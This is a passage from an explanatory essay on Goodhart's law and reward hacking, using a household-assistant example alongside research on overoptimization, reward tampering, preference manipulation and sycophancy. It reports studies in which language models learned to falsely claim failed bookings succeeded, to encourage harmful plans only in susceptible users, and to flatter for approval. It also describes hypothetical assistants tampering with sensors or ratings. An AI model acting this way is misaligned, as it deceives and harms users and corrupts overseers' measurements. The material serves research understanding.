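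Catastrophic Goodhart occurs when a policy earns an arbitrarily high score with no more true value than the model it started from. With heavy-tailed scores, this can happen even if the new policy barely differs from the old one. It gives almost the same answers as before but, very rarely, gives one with a score so large that it raises the average. A KL penalty, which penalizes a policy for departing from its starting point, therefore may not prevent the problem. Choosing the best of *n* answers can't inflate the average this way to the same degree, because it makes any given answer at most *n* times as likely. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds no severe version of the problem with this method for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. That result limits how high the score can go, but it doesn't ensure that the chosen answer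 is good, as the table of timetables shows.

### Strong, weak and benign

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Adrien Majka and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi drop the assumption that value and error are independent and sort the possible outcomes into four cases.

| Case | As the score threshold rises |
|---|---|
| None | Score and value stay positively correlated, and expected value approaches its maximum |
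| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but expected value still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Expected value stays below some level short of the maximum |
| Strong | Expected value falls to its minimum |

The table's labels differ from those of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, who call a case strong if more selection does harm. Their power-law example is strong by that definition but weak in the table, because value falls back only to its average.

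The model section of Majka and El-Mhamdi's paper defines the discrepancy as goal minus proxy, but the paper's results use proxy minus goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also use proxy minus goal, as do Kwa and colleagues. Under that definition, the dangerous errors are the large positive ones. A reader who assumed goal minus proxy would inspect the wrong tail and might wrongly conclude that dangerous errors are rare.

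For jointly normal value and error with covariance *c*, they find that selecting scores above a high threshold *m* gives an expected value of about

*m* · (Var(V) + *c*) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2*c*)

With equal variances and *c* = 0, this fraction is again one half. They assume that V varies more than X, which keeps the fraction positive and the outcome always benign. If the error varies more than the value, the fraction can be negative. For example, if Var(V) is 100, Var(X) is 225 and *c* is −120, the fraction is −20/85, so each extra point of score comes with a loss of nearly a quarter of a point of value, even without heavy tails. The silent household resembles this, because the score overstates wellbeing most when wellbeing is lowest.

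In one heavy-tailed example, value follows an exponential distribution with a minimum of 0, and the error tends to be larger when value is lower. Expected value then falls towards 0 as the threshold rises. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because an error of a given large size then occurs only when value is even closer to 0.

### Errors that depend on value

Dependence between error and value can do damage even when the average error is zero at every level of value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact when V is outside the range −1 to 1, and within that range it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre options, so expected value returns to 0. A household score would behave like this if it measured remarkable weeks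 perfectly and ordinary weeks roughly.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for normal errors whose spread depends on an option's true value. As the number of options grows, the true value of the highest-scoring option approaches the level where errors are most spread out. If that level is below average, choosing the highest score from enough options is worse than choosing at random. In one of the paper's simulations, this happened with a proxy that ranked pairs of options correctly about 83% of the time.

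How soon the damage appears depends on the gap between good and bad options. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If right answers have mean score μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and wrong answers have a lower mean μ₂ but a larger standard deviation σ₂, the wrong ones catch up at roughly

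*n*\* = exp((μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²))

Suppose good timetables score an average of 70 with a standard deviation of 8, and bad ones average 50 with a standard deviation of 16. The exponent is 400/128, so *n*\* is about 23. At that *n*, the best good timetable and the best bad one would both score about 90. This approximation assumes large *n* and ignores how common each kind is, so 23 is only a rough guide.

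Yano and colleagues checked the idea on many mathematics and programming problems, using an existing set of 10,000 answers to each. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, accuracy first rose and then fell as the reward model chose among more answers.

### Measuring the rise and fall

The standard measurement of this pattern comes from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied how true reward changes as optimisation pressure grows. Asking people to judge every stage would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion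 parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the model itself changes. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the model by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence between its new and original distributions of answers. For best-of-*n* the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 3.6 for *n* = 100. Gold reward, counted from 0 at the start, followed these curves:

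- best-of-*n*: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β differ between methods and reward models. Roughly, α describes how quickly gold reward improves at first, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola that peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to 0 at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If gold reward peaked at *n* = 100 answers, it would not return to its starting level until *n* reached about 5 million. For reinforcement learning, the curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to 0 at about 2.7 times that distance.

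Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxy models reached higher peaks and declined less. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. If Ruth chose between a few thousand pairs of Saturday plans, she would be just past that point.

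Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and then apply this to absurdly long ones. Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because gold reward would then always rise with the proxy. Kwa and colleagues later tested two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, so they suspect that the errors in Gao's experiment depended on value. The two explanations are compatible, because answers that exploit a feature like length are often bad.

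The experiment leaves out the gap between what people say they prefer and what is good for them, because the gold model's scores defined the truth. For a family trying to do well, that gap may be a larger source of error than the one the experiment measured.

### What later studies changed

The rise and fall has appeared in many other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found it in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted those results well, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about equally well, so we can be more confident in the general shape than in the exact formula.

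Checklists are no safer than learned reward models. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training a model on medical questions with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On a separate medical test, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

Sometimes the outcome that the proxy is meant to track hardly improves. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model being trained for legal reasoning answered 50% of 84 test questions correctly at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, while its proxy reward increased. The sample is small, but a larger comparison of the model before and after training also showed a large loss of accuracy. The model's answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

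Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias found one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They repeated Gao's experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold reward that best-of-*n* could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well.

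Either way, extra data has rapidly diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues explain this with a model in which answer quality is normally distributed. Comparisons give information only about the answers compared, and the best of *k* normal draws improves very slowly as *k* grows, as in the timetable example.

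Gui and colleagues offer the most reassuring evidence. They tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. The answers in the top eighth by score were worse than average in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving programming. Selecting by one model's scores worked best with only two answers to choose from. Three other models, including one with 340 billion parameters, made results worse as soon as there were two answers to choose from. These findings don't contradict those of Yano and colleagues, who used up to 10,000 answers, because a set of 32 can't show a decline that begins at several hundred.

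### What ordinary data do not reveal

To judge whether a harder search is safe, a practitioner would need to know how heavy the upper tail of the error is compared with that of true value, and whether errors vary more for bad options than for good ones. Practitioners normally can't learn either from their records, which contain the score M but not the true value V. If the scores look light-tailed, the errors probably are too, but only over the range the records cover.

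A score's correlation with value or its average accuracy can't show whether it is safe to choose the highest-scoring option, since both measures depend mostly on ordinary cases. Gui and colleagues consider two scores that are equally good guides to value except among a top fraction δ of options. When each score is used to choose from *n* options, the expected results can differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^*n* times the full range of value. If δ is one in a thousand, this limit is 1% of the range for *n* = 10 but 63% for *n* = 1,000. A defect that barely shows in small trials can therefore decide the outcome of a large search.

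Ruth, Owen and Kit would need about 19 years to try a thousand timetables at one a week, while the assistant can compare them all in one evening.

Searching for extreme scores reveals more than random sampling. Kwa and colleagues used an attack algorithm to look for text that one reward model would badly overrate. The scores it found were too low to cause a catastrophe, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible texts.

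People can also judge the top-scoring options for themselves. In Gui and colleagues' data, the true quality of the top-scoring answers predicted very well where a smaller search would do better. Ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it about as well, so everyday checks have some value. The spread of the top scores alone did not help. None of these checks covers searches larger than the sample. In one simulation with mildly heavy-tailed errors, true value was still rising at 512 options, although in theory it must eventually fall back to its average.

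## How the reading can rise while the household does not improve

In the timetable example, the assistant's search found forecasts that were already faulty. The assistant can also create errors, because its actions can directly change the readings and ratings that determine the score.

### From an action to a score

Suppose the assistant clears Ruth's Thursday evenings so that she can study. If the score works as the family hopes, the effect passes along a chain:

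action → wellbeing → body and mood → report or sensor → score

Ruth's life goes better because she is keeping up with her nursing course. She worries less and sleeps longer. Her watch records the extra sleep, and on Sunday she rates the week 80 instead of 70. The formula turns the reading and the rating into a higher score.

An action can also enter the chain at any of five points after wellbeing, raising the score without making the household better off.

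1. The action alters the sensor. If the kitchen speaker ends up in the spare room, it counts no raised voices.
2. The action alters the body but not the life. A sleep aid slows everyone's pulse, while the quarrels and the unpaid bills remain.
3. The action alters what people say. Owen rates the week higher because the assistant has just told him he was right about Kit's curfew.
4. The action alters what people want. Kit loses interest in her friends, so evenings at home no longer disappoint her.
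5. The action alters who is counted. If Ruth and Owen answer 90 and Kit answers 30, the mean is 70. If the assistant stops reminding Kit to answer and averages whatever answers it gets, the mean is 90.

Any of this is causal Goodhart when the assistant does it, and adversarial Goodhart when people do it for their own ends, as Kit did for extra pocket money.

The fourth route is the hardest to judge. If Kit truly no longer wants to see her friends, the simplest desire account of wellbeing implies that she loses nothing by staying in.

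### When tampering pays

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses "reward tampering" for inappropriate influence on the process that produces an agent's reward. The agent may change the rule that computes the reward or the feedback that trains this rule. It may also change the rule's input so that it no longer reflects the facts that matter to the task. Moving the speaker is input tampering. Sedation arguably is too, because the watch still measures the pulse correctly but a slow pulse no longer indicates a calm week.

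Reward hacking means getting reward without doing the intended task, and it covers more than tampering. An assistant that keeps the house calm by making Kit's decisions for her exploits the score without tampering, since the speaker and the formula work as designed. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) sort reward hacking into four levels. The lowest, which includes flattery, is exaggerating surface features that raters like, and the highest is tampering with tools, tests or sensors. They expect systems to move up the levels as capability increases.

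In an example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent on a small grid earns a point for each diamond it sees in a goal area and loses one for each rock. It sees only four squares at a time, and it can stick pictures of diamonds onto its own camera. It earns the most by covering its view of all four squares with these pictures and then going to the goal area.

An agent has an incentive to cause an event if it can cause it and the event increases the reward it observes. Everitt and colleagues check for such incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If no path of arrows runs from the agent's decisions through the sensor to the reward, the agent has no incentive to alter the sensor to increase its reward. If there is such a path, an incentive is possible but not certain, because the effect along the path could be zero or negative.

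The three ways to raise the household's score without improving its wellbeing depend on different conditions. Altering people's bodies requires control of the shopping list and a product that changes the readings. Altering what people say requires only the ability to send them messages. Altering who is counted raises the score if the formula averages only the answers it receives, but not if it counts a missing answer as 0.

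If the assistant also uses the watch to plan bedtimes, false readings from an altered sensor will lead it to plan badly, which gives it some reason to keep the watch accurate. Everitt and colleagues point out that this reason disappears if the agent plans from one set of observations and earns its reward from another.

An assistant that serves the family well still has an incentive to inflate the rating. If free Thursdays add 10 points to Ruth's rating and a compliment just before the question adds 5, the assistant scores highest by arranging both. Once it has made all the real improvements it can, the compliment may be the only way left to raise the score.

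### Changing what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose judgement of each action depends on a mental state that an AI system can change. In its main example, a system can expose a man, Bob, to conspiracy theories. He hates the first exposure and rates it at −100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so he rates each later exposure at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, converting him raises the total whenever it covers more than two steps.

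Using only Bob's original preferences removes the system's incentive to convert him. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one, and will bring him back if he begins to change his mind. Using only his final preferences is worse, because the system is then rewarded for converting him even over a single step.

The period over which a system adds up its rewards also matters. Suppose that talking Ruth out of her nursing course lowers her rating by 10 points a week for four weeks, while she regrets it, and then raises it by 5 points a week because she has less to worry about. The total turns positive in the thirteenth week. An assistant that adds up her ratings over one month has no reason to talk her out of the course, but one that adds them up over a year gains 200 points by doing so.

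Short periods have a different problem, because a system that looks only a short way ahead misses later losses. In Carroll and colleagues' example, clickbait attracts more clicks today but makes people trust the recommendations less later. Flattering Owen could work the same way if he eventually notices.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find fault with all of them. One of the most cautious allows a policy only if every version of the person would like it at least as much as having the system do nothing, which in Bob's case rules out every policy except doing nothing.

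Some influence is welcome, and tutors and therapists would be useless without it. Ruth might be right to give up the course. Carroll and colleagues show that the same numbers can describe influence that seems sinister or helpful, depending on the story attached to them. The mathematics can show that an assistant gains by changing Ruth's mind, but not whether the change is good for her.

### Pain scores in American hospitals

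Hospitals faced a similar problem with patients' reports of pain. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, introduced standards for pain management because doctors often underestimated and undertreated pain. *Perioperative Pain Management and Opioid Stewardship* describes the standards as well-intended but influenced by a mistaken view of how addictive opioids are. Pain became the "fifth vital sign", alongside blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature, and nurses had to treat it as an objective sign.

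Later, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, began adjusting payments to hospitals partly according to HCAHPS, a national survey of discharged patients. Patients who had needed pain medicine reported how often their pain was "well controlled" and how often staff did "everything they could" to help.

Critics argued that this rewarded doctors for prescribing too many opioids. An opioid can relieve pain during the hospital stay, which affects the patient's survey answers, but addiction may develop after the patient has returned the survey. According to the U.S. Pain Foundation, the critics included members of Congress, the American College of Emergency Physicians and a group called Physicians for Responsible Opioid Prescribing. This case differs from that of the sedated household because pain relief is a real benefit, but the critics worried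 that hospitals would prescribe opioids even when the risk outweighed the benefit.

For this to happen, clinicians had to believe that opioids improved their scores and change what they prescribed as a result. *A Multivariable Model of Parent Satisfaction, Pain, and Opioid Administration* suggests that doctors in emergency departments may fear low ratings if they undertreat pain, but says that research is mixed on whether painkillers raise adults' satisfaction.

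Several small studies suggest that opioids do little to raise patients' satisfaction. *Institutional Reductions in Opioid Prescribing Following Hip Arthroscopy* (Bloom, Manjunath and colleagues, 2021) compared patients at one New York institution before and after it cut opioid prescribing. Satisfaction scores did not change, though only 25 of the 113 patients had their operation after the cut. In *Postoperative Opioid Prescription Size and Patient-reported Consumption Following Gender-affirming Mastectomy*, patients who took opioids were about as satisfied with their pain treatment as those who took none. But every patient rated their satisfaction 4 or 5 out of 5, and those who took no opioids were in less pain. *Patient satisfaction and total hip arthroplasty* cites a finding that patients who received more opioids in the recovery room were less satisfied, perhaps because they were in more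 pain to begin with.

These studies can't rule out that doctors prescribed more because they expected better ratings. But the survey is unlikely to have been the main cause of the opioid epidemic, because American opioid prescribing had been rising since the 1990s and peaked around 2012, when the payment scheme was just starting. The direct financial stake was also small. In 2017 Medicare put about 2% of hospitals' basic inpatient payments at risk. A quarter of that depended on patients' experience, and pain was one of eight parts of that quarter, so the pain answers affected roughly 6 cents in every $100 of those payments. Managers could still have put pressure on doctors over the answers.

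CMS removed the pain questions from the payment formula anyway. Pain News Network's *Medicare Pain Questions Being Dropped in 2017* quotes CMS's explanation that there was "no empirical evidence of such an effect" but that it wanted to remove any financial pressure to overprescribe. CMS then replaced the survey's pain questions with ones about how often staff had talked to patients about their pain and its treatment.

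In 2018 CMS proposed dropping the new pain-management questions from HCAHPS too, out of an "abundance of caution", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS proposes nixing pain-management questions from HCAHPS in response to opioid epidemic*. CMS also worried that some hospitals were using the results to judge emergency departments, although the survey covers a different group of patients. It proposed removing the questions in January 2022, but after Congress passed a law on the opioid crisis, it removed them earlier, for patients discharged from October 2019.

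Removing the questions left the survey with none about pain, so a hospital that undertreats pain may not lose any points. Undertreatment was the reason for the 2001 standards. The decision may still have been right, but CMS made it without knowing whether the questions had done any harm.

### Training on users' approval

AI developers can observe this kind of incentive more directly, because they can train a system on approval and see what it learns. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with safety training, and had other language models play its users. Across 128,000 opening situations, the simulated users discussed a personal problem, asked for a booking, sought advice on trying something harmful or raised a political question. In each round, the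 researchers trained the model on conversations that had earned a clear thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then collected new ones with the updated model. They repeated this until approval stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the booking tool failed but the users couldn't see this. They tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In the conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement.

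At first, every user rewarded such answers. The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the personal-problem conversations susceptible, and the model learned to encourage those users' harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Two users whose descriptions were nearly identical except for character traits could get opposite answers. The effect persisted even when the descriptions didn't call the susceptible users gullible.

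The model gets the most approval by encouraging only the susceptible users, because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98%. This behavior is also hard to detect. On standard tests of flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced the harm very little, even when they made up 75% of it. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and learned to talk users out of booking.

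The simulated users were designed to reward harm, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would. It shows that training can lead a model to identify such people if they exist and their messages distinguish them from other users. The same harmful behaviours emerged in larger Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

This would be even easier for a household assistant, because it has detailed information about its three users. If Owen rewards agreement and Ruth rewards frankness, the assistant scores highest by agreeing with Owen and being frank with Ruth. Ruth might then sincerely say that the assistant is honest.

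OpenAI had a related problem with real users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it flatter people, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

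Before OpenAI released the new model, automated tests looked good and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went with the users' ratings. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over concerns about behaviour, even when the numbers look good. The company had made several changes at once and this was its own early diagnosis, so we can't tell from it how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

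### Flattery, dependence and wellbeing

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users whether or not they deserve it. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair their relationships but more trusting of the AI.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Some had no AI sessions, while the rest discussed personal dilemmas in twelve sessions with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of the same model. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group felt better after the conversations, found them more helpful and felt more understood. But they were less satisfied with their real social lives, averaging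 5.51 on a 7-point scale against 5.70. They also became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the AI as to close friends and family.

The difference in social satisfaction is small, and the researchers had planned that measure as exploratory. They found no significant effect on how much time people spent with others or how well other people seemed to understand them, and general mood did not differ between the versions. The dilemmas also involved questionable choices, where flattery is most likely to do harm. Even so, an assistant rewarded only by the rating after each conversation would have learned to flatter. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, rather than that its advice was more useful.

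An assistant may also score well on how often people follow its advice even if the advice does not improve their wellbeing. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, or about hobbies in the control group. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, but their wellbeing was no better than that of the control group.

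Evidence from everyday use is less controlled but much larger. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values, for example by sending a partner messages written entirely by the AI. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, found in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships.

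The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted on the AI's words and regretted it, but above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Users can therefore flag harm through their ratings if they notice it, but they give higher ratings than average when they don't.

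Problematic conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, which may partly reflect who was giving ratings. As models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people complain about them, and other kinds of conversation make up more of the sample. The composition of a sample can therefore change a result without anyone intending it.

Other findings suggest that the danger is not inevitable. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a type of reward model, that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking the answer it scored highest, from up to 32, did not substantially change the share of problematic answers, even though the researchers had written the prompts to provoke them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from AI on five consecutive days. Changes in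 how competent, useful and close the AI seemed came mainly from repeated use, and less from whether it had personal information about them. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of chatbot type in a four-week trial. Heavier voluntary use was associated with more loneliness and dependence, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

Neither study measures how much the newest assistants flatter. Ibrahim and colleagues instructed a November 2024 version of GPT-4o to be sycophantic, so their results concern the effects of flattery, not how common it is. Sharma and colleagues' data end in 2025.

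### Pleasing by selection or by intention

A system can produce misleading reports without intending to mislead. Suppose the assistant tries asking the Sunday question at forty different times and keeps the time with the highest ratings, which happens to be when the takeaway arrives. It can do this without any concept of hunger, gratitude or deception. An assistant that intends to mislead, by contrast, represents what Owen believes and acts to give him a false belief.

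The incentive to tamper is the same in both cases. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of intention by having one of their trained models write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user, and quite often included a willingness to deceive users for the users' own good. In rare cases it was openly harmful. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so Williams and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about intention.

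Changing the incentive without retraining the assistant would give better evidence of why it flatters Owen. If the family told it that his ratings no longer counted, an assistant that flattered him only out of habit would probably continue, while one that did it to get the rating would have no reason to continue.

The harm to Owen is similar either way. But once the family blocks one route to high ratings, an assistant that plans to obtain them can start looking for another immediately, while one shaped only by selection needs more trial and error to find one.

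### Why people's own reports still matter

Defenders of ratings can reply that Ruth, Owen and Kit know more about their own lives than any researcher can observe or any sensor can record. If Owen enjoys having the assistant write his messages, an outsider who calls this harmful may just be imposing different values. Sharma and colleagues hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and they accept that high ratings for problematic conversations could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

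The evidence against ratings also comes largely from self-reports, which revealed harm that people's immediate approval did not reflect. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants liked the sycophantic AI but also reported being less satisfied with their social lives. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, some Claude users wrote that they regretted sending messages the AI had drafted.

So the objection is to rewarding an assistant for a self-report it can influence. Self-reports can still be informative when nobody is trying to raise them. Kit's rating on Sunday and what she tells a friend on Monday are both self-reports, but the assistant is rewarded only for the rating.

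But asking again later does not always help. Most of the Claude users who had acted on false beliefs continued to believe them. Similarly, if Kit has stopped wanting to see her friends, she will truthfully say she is content whenever her parents ask. They would learn more by comparing her life now with what she said she wanted a year ago, and asking her how she came to change her mind.

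## How far the claim about every proxy holds

The silent and sedated weeks both score above 240, so some bad states score well on Ruth, Owen and Kit's measure. This alone doesn't show that the same is true of every other score they could have used. Maier, Maier and David (2025) come close to that view in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can turn human preferences into a formula without some mismatch, and that training adds further errors because models are finite, data are limited and optimisation stops early. They accept that optimisation stays useful when the error has thinner tails than the goal. But they think this is unlikely for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow in any direction the proxy doesn't constrain, so they call harm from strong optimisation a "plausible default".

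The mismatch between the proxy and household wellbeing is hard to deny, but by itself it shows only that the score is imperfect. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. Such a system is misaligned by one common definition, but a family served by it might notice nothing worse than having too much tea at home.

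The claim that every proxy admits bad states that score well is false if taken literally. For example, if the assistant could bring about only ordinary and good weeks, the family's existing score would have no high-scoring bad states. Whether the claim holds therefore depends on both the score and the assistant.

### When a score reverses a preference

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a score could ever make things worse. They compare policies rather than single states. Let J_V(π) be the total true value that policy π brings on average, and J_M(π) its average total score. V and M are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

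J_M(π) > J_M(π′) and J_V(π) < J_V(π′)

A score is unhackable if no change of policy raises the score while lowering the true value, V. An unhackable score may still rate two policies equally when one is better. A score that ranks all policies exactly as V does is always unhackable, and so is a trivial score, which gives every policy the same number. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other scores are unhackable.

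Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Score for each | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Hackable: the attic alone outscores the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Unhackable |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Hackable: attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) outscore the kitchen (worth 3) |

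A score can therefore leave out a room, or ignore differences between rooms, without reversing any preference. This holds, roughly, as long as everything it ignores adds up to no more than any one thing it counts.

### What a coin toss changes

Leaving only the kitchen out of the score is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose it tosses a coin and cleans the attic only on heads. On average, this policy scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5. Cleaning the kitchen scores 0 but is worth 1, so the worse policy gets the higher score.

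Skalse and colleagues proved that an unhackable pair of functions must either rank all policies in the same order or include a trivial function. Their result applies over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose at random. A drawing can show why it holds for policies that toss a coin at the start and then stick to one plan.

1. Plot each policy as a point, with its average true value on the horizontal axis and its average score on the vertical axis.
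2. Choosing at random between two policies can produce any point on the line between them, so the points form a shape without dents or holes.
3. If the shape has any area, it contains two points of which one is higher and further to the left. That policy has a higher score and a lower true value, so the pair is hackable.
4. If the shape has no area, it is a line. A falling line also makes the pair hackable. On a horizontal line every policy has the same score, and on a vertical line every policy has the same true value. On a rising line, score and value agree about every pair of policies.

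A policy that decides afresh in each situation can't copy such a mixture, so Skalse and colleagues needed a longer proof for policies of that kind. The proof relies on average total reward being a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Their theorem covers any set of policies with some volume, so the problem remains even if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that almost always act the same way in a given situation.

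The claim about every proxy does not hold for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues show this by gradually altering the true reward until it reverses the order of two policies. Along the way, the altered reward rates the two equally. At that point it is an unhackable score, because it loses a distinction between policies without reversing one. The list needs at least three genuinely different policies, because with only two, a score that rated them equally would be trivial. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, the one that scores best and a reference policy. The score then fails only if it puts those two in the wrong order.

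### Hackable scores that do no harm

Suppose the assistant has three plans for Saturday, with true values of 60, 70 and 100 and scores of 190, 220 and 230. The score ranks them correctly. But tossing a coin between the worst and the best plans has an average value of 80 and an average score of 210, so the middle plan scores higher than the coin toss even though its true value is lower. The true value and the score are therefore a hackable pair, yet an assistant that maximises the score will choose the best plan.

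The definition also counts excellent policies that score badly, but these rarely matter. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They call their definition arguably too strict and warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement clearly too restrictive. It also raises the opposite problem with the example of a score equal to minus the true reward. Pursuing that score does harm, but nobody would call it a proxy, so a theory of proxy failure has to say which scores count as reasonable. An obvious answer is to count only scores close to the true reward, and Cross and colleagues worked out how much protection this closeness gives.

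### One wrong state

In Cross and colleagues' simplest model, the world has N states, and true value V and the score M both run from 0 to 1. A score passes the test if it differs from V in at most a fraction β of the states. A score is catastrophic if average true value falls to that of the worst state as optimisation power grows, regardless of the starting probabilities or the kind of optimiser the agent uses.

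If no state is perfect, meaning that V is below 1 everywhere, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when β is at least 1/N. Ruling out every such proxy therefore requires a test that allows no errors. The proof uses a proxy that equals V except at the worst state, which it scores 1, above every other state.

Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. People want both trains to go straight. A train that turns loses time, and if both turn, they crash.

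| Train 1 | Train 2 | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Straight | Turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Turns | Straight | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Turns | Turns | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The score is exactly right about three of the four states, but an agent that maximises it still crashes the trains. Ten switches would have 1,024 settings, and a test would have to rule out an error in every one.

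The more perfect states there are, the more errors a proxy needs to be catastrophic. If *k* states have a true value of 1, and V takes at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy needs at least *k* + 1 errors, because it must score every perfect state too low and the worst state too high. For a household with 1,000 possible weeks, 50 of them perfect, a score that is wrong for 50 weeks or fewer cannot be catastrophic in this sense.

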